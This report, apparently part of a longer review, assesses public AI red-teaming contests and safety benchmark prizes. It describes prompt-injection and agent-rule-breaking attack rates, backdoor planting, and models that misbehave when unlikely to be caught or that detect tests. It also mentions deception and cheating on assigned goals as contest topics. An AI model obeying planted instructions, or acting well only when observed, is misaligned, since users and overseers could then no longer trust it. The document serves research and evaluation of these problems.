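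The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were not all tested on the same scenarios, because three could not process images and were left out of those in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often in those scenarios, at 16.2%. Without them, the model would still have come last, but by much less.

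The number of successful attacks is also a poor guide to the number of distinct weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. An attack that differed by a few words counted again, and one person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns more generally that a larger set of findings may contain the same attack repeated.

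Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind and say that nobody should read them as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off the extra filters that normally screen an agent's inputs and outputs. The rates are better evidence of large differences between models. Participants' choices could easily explain a gap between 1.0% and 1.3%, but are unlikely to explain the 17-fold gap between the top and the bottom on their own.

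### Contests with other aims

The Arena contests measure how often skilled attackers can get an agent to break its rules. Other organisers have used public red teaming to find out what ordinary people notice, or what goes wrong in languages that a developer's staff do not speak.

In September and October 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise with NIST as part of a pilot for the Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. These failures are mild by the standards of AI safety, but almost anyone can recognise them, which suits an exercise open to all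 adult residents.

The 30 highest scorers then went to a cybersecurity conference that October, where they tested office software that four companies or other owners had submitted. The organisers also asked them whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful for this work. Most competitions give participants a definition of harm and score them against it, without asking them to assess it.

In late 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on a challenge covering nine countries and languages, held online and in person. Participants looked for cultural bias, which a judge who knows only English and American norms would often miss. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced data for new benchmarks and that the Singapore government is following up on the gaps the exercise revealed.

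Their paper argues that such exercises deliver "meaningful results". It describes who took part and how the events worked, but gives no figures for what participants found. The organisers and a member of the Singapore agency's staff helped write it. The paper is good evidence that a government can recruit a broad group of testers, but only weak evidence of how much those testers add.

OpenAI's contest of August 2025 instead rewarded vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. The company had just released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. It offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The topics included deception, cheating on assigned goals, and deliberate underperformance in tests. Entrants had to explain their findings in written reports to a panel of judges.

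Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing symposium from a participant's perspective. The competition received more than 600 submissions, and fifteen teams presented their work after talks by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. His favourite entry examined the model's internal activity to explain why an attack worked, and its finding also held for another OpenAI model. A contest that pays by the number of successful attacks would give no credit for that explanation.

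| Contest | Size | What counted | Who set the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Almost 2,000 participants | Breaking an agent's written rules | The organisers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 464 participants | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | Gray Swan, with developers and government institutes |
| ARIA pilot | 457 enrolled | Bad food advice, travel errors, spoilers | NIST's ARIA programme |
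| Singapore challenge | Nine countries | Bias across languages and cultures | The Singapore agency and Humane Intelligence |
| gpt-oss contest | Over 600 submissions | Vulnerabilities not reported before | OpenAI |

### The competitions of 2026

By 2026 the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists an edition in the first quarter and others in April, June, July and August. Frequent editions keep the test current, because an attack that worked on last year's models may not work on newer ones.

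The largest contest of the year, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it offered $300,000 in prizes, seven and a half times the fund of the 2025 Arena. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants attacked agents in the form companies sell them, which answers one complaint about the earlier contests. Reflection AI helped pay for the prizes and also entered its own model, Beam.

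Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since the first Arena contest in September 2024. At that time, participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. He also said that attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

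A very different contest shows that the number of participants means little by itself. Stormrae (2026), a cryptocurrency company, announced in March that 14,959 people had tried to persuade an AI agent to hand over its prize money. Five succeeded and shared more than $28,000. Participants sent 64,526 messages, about four each, compared with some 900 attempts per person in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. They also paid for their attempts, and most of that money went into the prize fund. The company calls the contest a new benchmark for public red teaming, but Stormrae's figures come from a press release and have no outside confirmation.

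### Who chooses, who judges and who pays

The scorer in DARPA's speech tests had no system of its own and nothing to sell to the teams. The main red-teaming competitions only partly meet that standard.

Anthropic proposed the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and advised on its design. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart commented on the scenarios and the scoring. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the report on the competition, which found Anthropic's models the hardest to break.

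There is no sign that anyone rigged the contest. Participants could not see the models' names, and in most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. Meta was more involved in the scenarios than Anthropic was, yet its model did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A subtler bias in the choice of problems is more plausible. A developer is likely to propose a contest about a problem it has already been working on, and there is no ranking for problems that no sponsor proposed.

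Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the Arena. Forbes' profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance use its services. Zico Kolter, who founded Gray Swan with Fredrikson, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company's main products are an automated attacker and a filter for AI systems. It trains both on data from the Arena, so participants are in effect supplying training data to a company that investors value at $200 million. One participant, a security engineer, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year.

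The company has tried to address the worry about its independence. In December Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chip maker Nvidia. It says it pays for these evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. Others may reuse the results if they credit the company. These are real improvements on a contest that sponsors pay for, but Gray Swan still earns its income from firms that it ranks. Among the first results, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates of cheating on assigned tasks, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Those rates may well be accurate, but both companies are Gray Swan customers, and the finding would be more convincing from a laboratory that worked for neither.

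The sponsors also supply unreleased models, knowledge of how people use agents in practice, and most of the money, all of which a contest needs. A government could pay for the prizes instead, as the UK AI Security Institute partly did, but it would still need the developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

### Do contests change anything?

Jen Weedon, who has led red teaming at a technology company, credits OpenAI with inviting outsiders in to its contest in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (2025). But she objects that by asking for new vulnerabilities, the company passed over familiar harms, such as child sexual abuse material, harmful misinformation, and attachments to chatbots that could end in tragedy. She asks whether such exercises really examine a system or mainly serve as accountability rituals, which let a company say it has tested its product.

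OpenAI reasonably asked for novelty, since a company gains little from paying for problems it already knows about. But Weedon notes that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known and whether anyone had dealt with them. Without a list of known vulnerabilities and fixes, entrants can't tell what counts as new, and the public can't tell whether OpenAI left out familiar harms because it had them under control.

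Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more broadly in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way to question an entire plan, including whether to build the thing at all, and that AI companies have narrowed it to searching finished models for flaws. They say it becomes performative unless an organisation tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. A practical test for empty ritual is therefore whether a company can show what it changed as a result of red teaming.

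There is little public evidence on how much these contests improve models' robustness. Gray Swan passes each developer the attacks on its own models, and Fredrikson says that models have become more robust, but developers also do a great deal of work in-house. Nobody has published a record that traces a contest's findings through to fixes. Findings from the gpt-oss contest could protect only later models because, as Weedon says, OpenAI cannot recall or update copies that people have already downloaded.

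### Do outsiders find what staff miss?

The organisers' main argument for opening red teaming to the public is that a company's own staff have blind spots. OpenAI argued that finding subtle flaws "benefits from thousands of independent minds". Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house testers may know too much about the system to test it blind, tend to use the company's own categories of harm, and are often too similar to one another.

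Some facts support this. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom an AI company would probably not have hired as a tester. Participants in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge broke every model they were given, including models from companies with their own red teams. But the companies' staff may have known about the weaknesses and released the models anyway, because no one has a complete defence. A fair test would give a staff team and a public group the same model and the same amount of time, then compare what each found.

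The closest thing to such a comparison is between human red-teamers and an AI model. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results for GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models. In a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had seen in training. Human participants had succeeded in only a small share of them. Such a comparison depends on how many attempts each side gets.

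If the result holds up, the number of human attackers will matter less. People would still be valuable for noticing harms that nobody had thought to list. But the organizers of most big contests never ask for that, because they set the goal in advance and pay participants for reaching it. Despite Weedon's criticisms, the gpt-oss contest came closer to asking for it, since entrants chose what to report within broad topics.

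### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) directly tests how much the wording of the task matters. It first reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that used people and 190 that were automated. Their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others specified a single risk and broke it down into subcategories.

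The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human participants, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five models with downloadable weights, making 22,500 attempts in total. They discarded faulty responses, and another AI model judged the remaining 20,812.

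| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in some detail / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Examples were associated with the largest difference, more than seven percentage points. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may draw attention to the harm and prompt the model to refuse. This part of the study is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions themselves. These came with the five original texts, so the study is in effect comparing five documents that also differ in many other ways.

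Deliberately varying the level of detail in the description made a smaller difference, and the effect depended on the type of harm, so no single level suits every exercise. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest description to 12.5% with the most precise. For psychological harm, it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, with a dip to 16.0% in between.

The study's boldest claim is that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. In its statistical analysis, a typical change of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. The first would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%, and the second would raise it to about 21%. But the five models had a lot in common, since three came from the French company Mistral and two from the Chinese GLM family. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena covered a wider range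 of models and found a 17-fold difference in success rates among them. In a contest like that, the choice of model probably matters far more than the choice of harm.

The attackers in the experiment were also AI models, and nobody has yet shown that human attackers would respond to a definition or an example in the same way. The main patterns did recur when the researchers used a more advanced model, first as the attacker and then as the target. Google paid for part of the work, several of its employees are co-authors, and a Google model did the judging.

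When a contest finds few failures of some kind, the model may be robust, or the instructions may have steered participants elsewhere. Readers can't tell which without seeing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisers to publish them, or at least describe them in a standard way when the full text might help someone do harm.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Instructions are usually fairly safe to publish. It is harder to decide whether to publish the attacks, because criminals as well as researchers can use a collection of inputs that reliably make AI agents leak records or move money.

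Dziemian and colleagues published their scenarios and scoring software, but only 95 of the 2,679 attacks in their benchmark. Those 95 targeted one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and had not worked on any closed model. Outside researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. The ranked companies can therefore study much of the evidence behind the ranking, but independent academics can see very little of it.

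Because the Agent Red Teaming leaderboard is private, nobody outside this circle can check how many of the benchmark's 4,700 attacks are close copies of one another, or whether errors like the repeated "week-end" got past the stricter judge. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge, by contrast, published their networks, which let the TrojAI researchers check the result years later.

Publishing the attacks after a delay would help only somewhat. Developers can train new models to resist old attacks, but copies of older open models remain in use and no one can update them all. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in the contest 44% to 81% of the time. Researchers would most like to study these attacks, which would also do the most damage if misused.

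An independent laboratory could inspect the private data under a confidentiality agreement and publish its verdict. NIST played a similar role in TrojAI. A body with no part in the contest would be a better choice than the UK AI Security Institute, which has the data and the expertise but sponsored the Agent Red Teaming Challenge and helped write the report. Organisers could also release much more without helping attackers: the number of attempts on each model in each scenario, the share of successes from the ten most productive participants, and the error rate that human judges find in a random sample of passes.

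## What happens when researchers compete to write the benchmarks?

Two competitions, each with a $250,000 prize pool, paid people to work out what researchers should be testing, whereas in most red-teaming contests the organisers decide what counts as a failure and pay people to cause it. The Inverse Scaling Prize ran in 2022 and asked for small new tests. SafeBench opened in 2024 and accepted full-scale benchmarks, including some already published elsewhere.

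### Why pay for a test?

A prize for the best solution needs an agreed problem, and in 2022 alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, had few. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize*, the contest's launch post, said that no good set of benchmarks existed for checking whether a model's training goal matched what people want. Laboratories instead used general tests of language ability, which mostly measure something else, or human ratings, which are slow and expensive. They also relied on a few existing tests, such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and so risked tuning their methods to those tests.

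The organisers also wanted ideas from outside their own circle, and thought the task was concrete enough for people new to alignment (whether contests recruit such people is discussed in the next section). But they wrote that, at worst, the contest could be a distraction or encourage false confidence that large language models are safe by default.

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that ran SafeBench, gave a more general reason: "Metrics drive the ML [machine learning] field." If researchers are drawn to problems that come with a score, someone who wants more safety research can encourage it by creating safety benchmarks.

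### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text. As developers add computing power, data and parameters, the models' average error falls predictably, and the models usually improve at other tasks too. Inverse scaling is the exception, in which larger models do worse on a task. The organisers suspected that it was often a sign that training was actively teaching models something people don't want. If so, the problem would get worse with each new generation of models.

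The contest ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022, in two rounds. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' report, describes the rules. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. They could not simply ask a model for propaganda or hate speech, because larger models would be expected to write it better. The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000.

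As an automatic check, the contest's organisers ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not try. In effect, they held out models instead of questions, which exposed any entrant who had only collected questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. Expert reviewers then scored each entry from 1 to 5 on qualities such as harmfulness, novelty and coverage. An entrant could also have faked inverse scaling by swapping the right and wrong answers, so hired workers answered a sample of the questions. On the winning tasks, the workers agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

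One of the permitted metrics could be used to fake the effect more subtly. It measured the gap between a model's results on two prompts, and a growing gap counted as a sign of bias. Suppose a small model scores 1 on both prompts and a larger model scores 3 on one and 2 on the other. The larger model is better at both, yet the gap has grown from 0 to 1. The organisers noticed this and asked anyone using the metric for control experiments. None of the winners used the metric.

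The contest drew 50 submissions in the first round and 49 in the second. Some were improved versions of earlier entries, so the organisers counted just over 80 distinct ones. They awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prize. They therefore paid out at most $55,000 of the $250,000.

*Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners* reported that "Robust inverse scaling is rare and idiosyncratic". Many of the tasks that did show it seemed niche, and few pointed to a serious risk. The organisers deserve credit for withholding the $100,000 prize, since awarding it would have made the contest look better. The low yield is also a result. Dozens of teams, with free access to models for those who needed it, looked for a failure that was robust, broad and plainly dangerous. None found one that satisfied the judges, though they had only four months and the models of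 2022.

### Why larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the eleven winning tasks by suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | 4 | Told to end a famous saying with the word "heavy", the model gives the usual ending |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training data | 1 | The model rejects a valid logical argument that people also often get wrong |
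| The model does an easier, similar task | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, the model picks "dog" |
| Worked examples in the prompt mislead the model | 2 | The model judges a bet by how it turned out |

The betting task, Hindsight Neglect, shows how a model can fail because it has become more capable. A man takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. His expected result was 0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50, a loss of $46.70, so he made a bad decision even though he won. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Small models miss this pattern and more or less guess. Larger models pick it up and answer that the man decided well because he won.

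The logic task, Modus Tollens, is much weaker evidence because the correct answer to every one of its 1,236 questions was "Yes". A program that always answers "Yes" would score 100%. In most model families the smaller models scored close to 100% and the larger ones close to 0%, but the larger models may only have switched from one default answer to another, rather than become worse at reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say it probably explains the extreme scores. The judges could have caught it by requiring a baseline that always gives the same answer.

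### Then still larger models improved

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google soon tested the winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models whose largest member was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), they report that only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. On the remaining task, it rose throughout.

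Wei and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that a medium-sized model can do the easier task hidden inside the question, while a large one can ignore it. In the beagle example, a small model can't handle the question format, so its answers are no better than chance. A medium-sized one can identify beagles as dogs but doesn't account for the word "not", so it does worse than chance. A large enough model should account for the "not".

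The recovery was only partial on most of the six tasks. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on four of them, including the beagle questions and the famous sayings, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. They describe a strong recovery on only two, Hindsight Neglect and a task about rounding numbers. Wei and colleagues also say the tasks are not solved, since even the best model often scored close to chance.

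The list of causes was a poor guide to which tasks would recover. McKenzie and colleagues argue that larger models should eventually overcome an easier task or misleading examples, and that the effect of memorised text is harder to predict. On PaLM, performance improved on both tasks with misleading examples, but on only two of the four with an easier task, the same as for memorised text. Eleven tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

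OpenAI's GPT-4 gave mixed results. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. On the famous sayings, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. A commenter on the winners' announcement pointed out that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid such mistakes, and suggested that future contests keep half of their tasks secret. The Inverse Scaling Prize released the data for all its winning tasks, so later models' good scores on them are hard to interpret.

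These results seriously weakened the prize's premise. The organisers had hoped to find behaviour that gets predictably worse as models grow, and the most natural reason to care about it was that future models would be worse still. Results from PaLM showed that these trends could not simply be extended to larger models. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, performance became U-shaped or flat on the four tasks where it had still been getting worse with scale. A failure that one example can largely repair looks more like a half-learned skill than a deep conflict between the training goal and what people want. Wei and colleagues note, however, that most people who use a language model never supply a worked example.

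A weaker version of the premise still holds: training a model to predict text can make it worse at following instructions over some range of sizes. Another commenter argued that the reversals are a reason for concern. An AI system's early attempts at deception might be so clumsy that it does worse than an honest system, which would reassure people until a larger model deceived successfully. The contest provides no evidence about deception, but it does show that a downward trend is a bad reason to stop worrying.

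The winning task with the most practical importance was probably Prompt Injection, which tested whether a model would obey an instruction hidden in text that it was supposed only to copy or capitalise. As models grew, they first got better at ignoring the instruction and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues expected such weaknesses to keep growing with scale. That forecast was probably too gloomy, since the later Agent Red Teaming Challenge found only that more capable models were not reliably harder to break, but the problem has lasted. The task is the best evidence that the prize brought in some foresight from outsiders, because the judges gave it $5,000 in a year when few people worried about prompt injection, and by 2026 Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in a single contest devoted to it.

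Other researchers have extended the idea of inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), partly inspired by the prize, presents tasks on which models do worse as they spend more computation on an answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems in standard benchmarks that larger models get wrong more often than smaller ones, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. It calls the effect very large, but it calculates the size only on problems it has already classed as inverse, which guarantees a large figure. The more useful finding is that the pattern recurs in four model families.

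### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety asked for more ambitious entries in SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences. It opened on 25 March 2024, accepted entries until 25 February 2025 and received nearly 100. Benchmarks could address robustness, monitoring, alignment, or the use of machine learning against wider risks. The four judges were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, Mark Greaves of AI2050, Bo Li of the University of Chicago and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

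*Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a public list of contests, gives six criteria. A benchmark had to assess safety clearly, progress on it had to be beneficial, and it had to be fine-grained, easy to evaluate, suitably difficult and supplied with code. The center's own announcement set the most demanding condition, that entries "must clearly delineate safety and capabilities". More capable models tend to do better on almost any test, so a benchmark without this separation can reward a developer for ordinary progress as if it were progress in safety (a later section covers how researchers measure the overlap).

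The center announced eight winners in April 2025. The first three in the table received $50,000 each, and the others $20,000.

| Winner | What it tests | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | A more capable hacker |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent can do its job while resisting instructions planted in the data it reads | A more useful or more secure agent |
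| BackdoorLLM | How well eight ways of planting hidden behaviour work on language models | A more vulnerable model |
| CVE-Bench | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical weaknesses in real web applications | A more capable hacker |
| JailBreakV | Whether attacks designed for text-only models also work on models that accept images | A more vulnerable model |
| Poser | Whether a detector can tell from a model's internals that it misbehaves when unlikely to be caught | A better detector |
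| Situational Awareness Dataset | How much a model knows about itself and its circumstances | A more self-aware model, in this limited sense |
| BioLP-bench | Whether a model can find and correct mistakes in biology laboratory protocols | A more capable laboratory assistant |

Half of the winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench and the Situational Awareness Dataset) measure capabilities that could make a model dangerous, so they can't separate safety from capabilities in the usual sense. They are still useful, since a developer needs to know how well a model can hack before deciding how to restrict it. But they don't clearly meet the criterion that progress on the benchmark should be beneficial, because a model that improves on Cybench is better at hacking. The judges presumably had in mind the benefit of knowing about such capabilities.

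AgentDojo fits the rule better because it tests an agent's usefulness and its security side by side, so a developer can't present a gain in one as a gain in the other. For example, an agent that refused to do anything would be perfectly secure but score zero for usefulness.

The judges said they awarded the first prizes for relevance to today's safety problems, use on the most advanced models and large datasets. The center singled out Poser and the Situational Awareness Dataset as unusual and asked for more like them, but neither won a first prize. The prize money would probably influence what entrants build next more than the center's praise.

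### What happened to Cybench and the Situational Awareness Dataset

Researchers from Stanford Law School's laboratory for regulation and evaluation and the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models built Cybench together. Its exercises come from "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using Cybench when it won, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that announced the results, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

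Scores then rose quickly. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. *Section 3: Cyber*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's test results and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The two sources may have used different set-ups, so the jump between them is approximate. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises because of technical constraints.

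The summary gives Opus 4.6's 100% as the success rate on a single attempt, but AI World says the model reached it only when allowed 30 attempts at each exercise. That would be a much weaker result, since even a model that solves an exercise one time in five would almost certainly succeed at least once in 30 tries. Both say Mythos Preview needed only one attempt.

AI World also quotes Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 as calling Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". The card dates from February 2026, ten months after the prize. The benchmark may still distinguish between weaker models, since LLM Stats' *CyBench* page lists xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%.

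Perfect scores are a particular problem in a test of dangerous abilities. While scores on Cybench were low, they could give a developer some reassurance. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do than the test requires. Anthropic now also reports results on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks in which models try to reproduce weaknesses in real open-source software.

The Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions. Some ask a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour, and others ask it to judge whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. The ability to spot a test matters for every other safety benchmark, because a model with that ability could behave well only when someone is checking. Yet the center's announcement names no institute or company that was using the dataset, and Cybench is the only winner for which it names any. One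 likely reason is that developers need a hacking score to decide whether a model can be released without restrictions. It is less obvious what they should do about a high score for self-knowledge.

### Did the prizes cause the work?

SafeBench probably caused little of its winners' work. Its rules allowed any benchmark released after the competition opened, even one with a finished paper. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, AgentDojo's developers had released it in 2024 and presented it at that year's NeurIPS conference, before the deadline for entries. Cybench's paper appeared in August 2024, five months after SafeBench opened, and two government institutes had adopted the benchmark before it won. Split equally among the paper's 27 authors, the $50,000 prize would have come to less than $2,000 each. A research group would be unlikely to take on a project of that size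 for a small chance at that much money.

A prize can still affect work it did not start. SafeBench required winners to publish their code and data, with exceptions for dangerous material, and it brought eight benchmarks to the attention of potential users. Some authors may also have improved their documentation to enter.

The Inverse Scaling Prize is much more likely to have prompted the work submitted to it. It asked for examples that nobody had documented, and a single person could produce one in a few weeks. The organisers supplied software and gave people without funding credits to run OpenAI's models. They sent first-round entrants reviews and results from the private models, and published a list of ideas partway through the second round. Two of the first-round winners used the second round to improve their datasets.

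This difference in cause probably helps explain the difference in quality. In a few months, entrants could write several hundred questions from a template, and the organisers complained that this made many tasks narrow. Cybench and AgentDojo were large research projects, which a prize paid on completion can reward but can't fund. A sponsor who wants a benchmark of that kind on a neglected subject would do better to offer a grant at the start. Organisers of future prizes could also ask entrants when they began work, which would replace most of this guesswork with data.

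## Do competitions and workshops bring researchers into AI safety?

SafeBench mostly rewarded people who were already building safety benchmarks, so it probably added few researchers to the field. Its organiser, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes its competitions, workshops and courses as ways of "lowering barriers to entry" and expanding the community. Contests do attract people who have never worked on safety, and a few of them now have jobs in the field. There is very little evidence on how many would have entered it anyway, and CAIS's own estimate of the effect rests on guesses.

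### How a contest could create a community

A doctoral student in image recognition who knows nobody in AI safety and wants to study trojans by herself would have to train hundreds of networks, plant faults in some of them and work out how to score a detector. A challenge gives her the networks, a baseline and the scoring code. Organisers can make entry easier still. *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* recommends giving entrants code to copy and adapt, and a submission template so clear that they need no other instructions. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had separate subtracks for a base model and a large one "to enable broader participation" (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023).

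A leaderboard score lets researchers elsewhere see that a student's detector beats theirs, which gives them a reason to find out how it works. A high place also gives her credit that doesn't depend on who her supervisor is. Winners help to write the joint paper and speak at the workshop, where they get to know each other. Participants who don't win may also meet people. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge offered free or cheaper registration for its online workshop, and in *TDC 2023 Update* (2023) the organisers invited every participant to a three-hour session in New Orleans, which people could also join online. If the competition runs again the next year, the student has a reason to carry on.

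Any of these steps could fail. She might already specialize in trojans, enter only for the prize money, or make friends at the workshop and then take a job outside AI safety.

| Step | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Ready data and code cut the cost of entry | Entrants with no earlier work on the subject, who would not have started without the materials |
| A common score lets strangers compare work | Teams adopting methods from teams they had no previous link with |
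| Ranking gives newcomers credit | Newcomers who placed well getting more interviews, jobs or grants than similar people who just missed out |
| Joint papers and workshops create acquaintances | Later papers by entrants who had never worked together before |
| Repeated editions keep people in the field | The share of entrants who return, or who still publish on safety a few years later |

Most rows also require comparing participants with similar people who did not take part, because a safety contest attracts people who are already curious about safety. Organisers usually publish the number of sign-ups instead.

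### Sign-ups and drop-outs

That number overstates participation by a lot. In September 2025, HackerOne, which connects firms with freelance security researchers, and Hack The Box, a hacking-practice site, ran a ten-day red-teaming contest with 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives figures for each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of registrations |
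|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 100% |
| Solved at least one task | 217 | 43% |
| Opened the last task | 170 | 34% |
| Solved the last task | 74 | 15% |

About two thirds of the 217 active entrants failed to solve the last task, but even more people never solved any task. Bozdemir and colleagues take this as a sign that red teaming has a moderate barrier to entry. That is hard to judge because their definition of "active" doesn't distinguish people who tried all evening and solved nothing from people who forgot about the event.

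Other figures from the contest suggest that many of the 287 missing entrants never really started. Participants opened tasks 2,116 times and solved them 1,772 times, so 344 sessions were unsuccessful. At least 96 of those came from active entrants who were stuck on the last task. The remaining 248 at most, fewer than one per missing entrant, include every attempt by the 287 as well as everyone else's failures on the other ten tasks. The people who did start found it easy, and half of them solved their first task within about 19 minutes of opening one. Simpler tasks would not have kept many more people if the main cause was forgetfulness or a busy week.

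Those who solved one task usually went on to solve most of the others. The median active entrant solved ten of the 11, and 72 solved them all. This shows that the puzzles held people's attention for ten days, which is a long way from joining a research field. (It is also unclear how many people were involved, since the paper counts the 217 as players in some places and teams in others.)

Participants dropped out of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge at a similar rate, and only 70 of the 193 registered teams submitted anything. Events that select their participants or bring them together in person seem at first sight to keep more of them. The research group EleutherAI ran its Summer of Open AI Research somewhat like a hackathon, and 99 of the 142 people it accepted (70%) were still active at the end. Apart Research, which runs weekend AI safety hackathons, held one across Latin America, Africa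 and Asia-Pacific. At the Bogotá site, 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report.

But more than 500 people had applied to EleutherAI, and 179 to the Bogotá site. Just under 20% of EleutherAI's applicants and about 14% of Bogotá's completed the program, both well below the 43% of HackerOne's registrants who solved at least one task. Completion rates from two events are hard to compare unless both are counted from the same stage.

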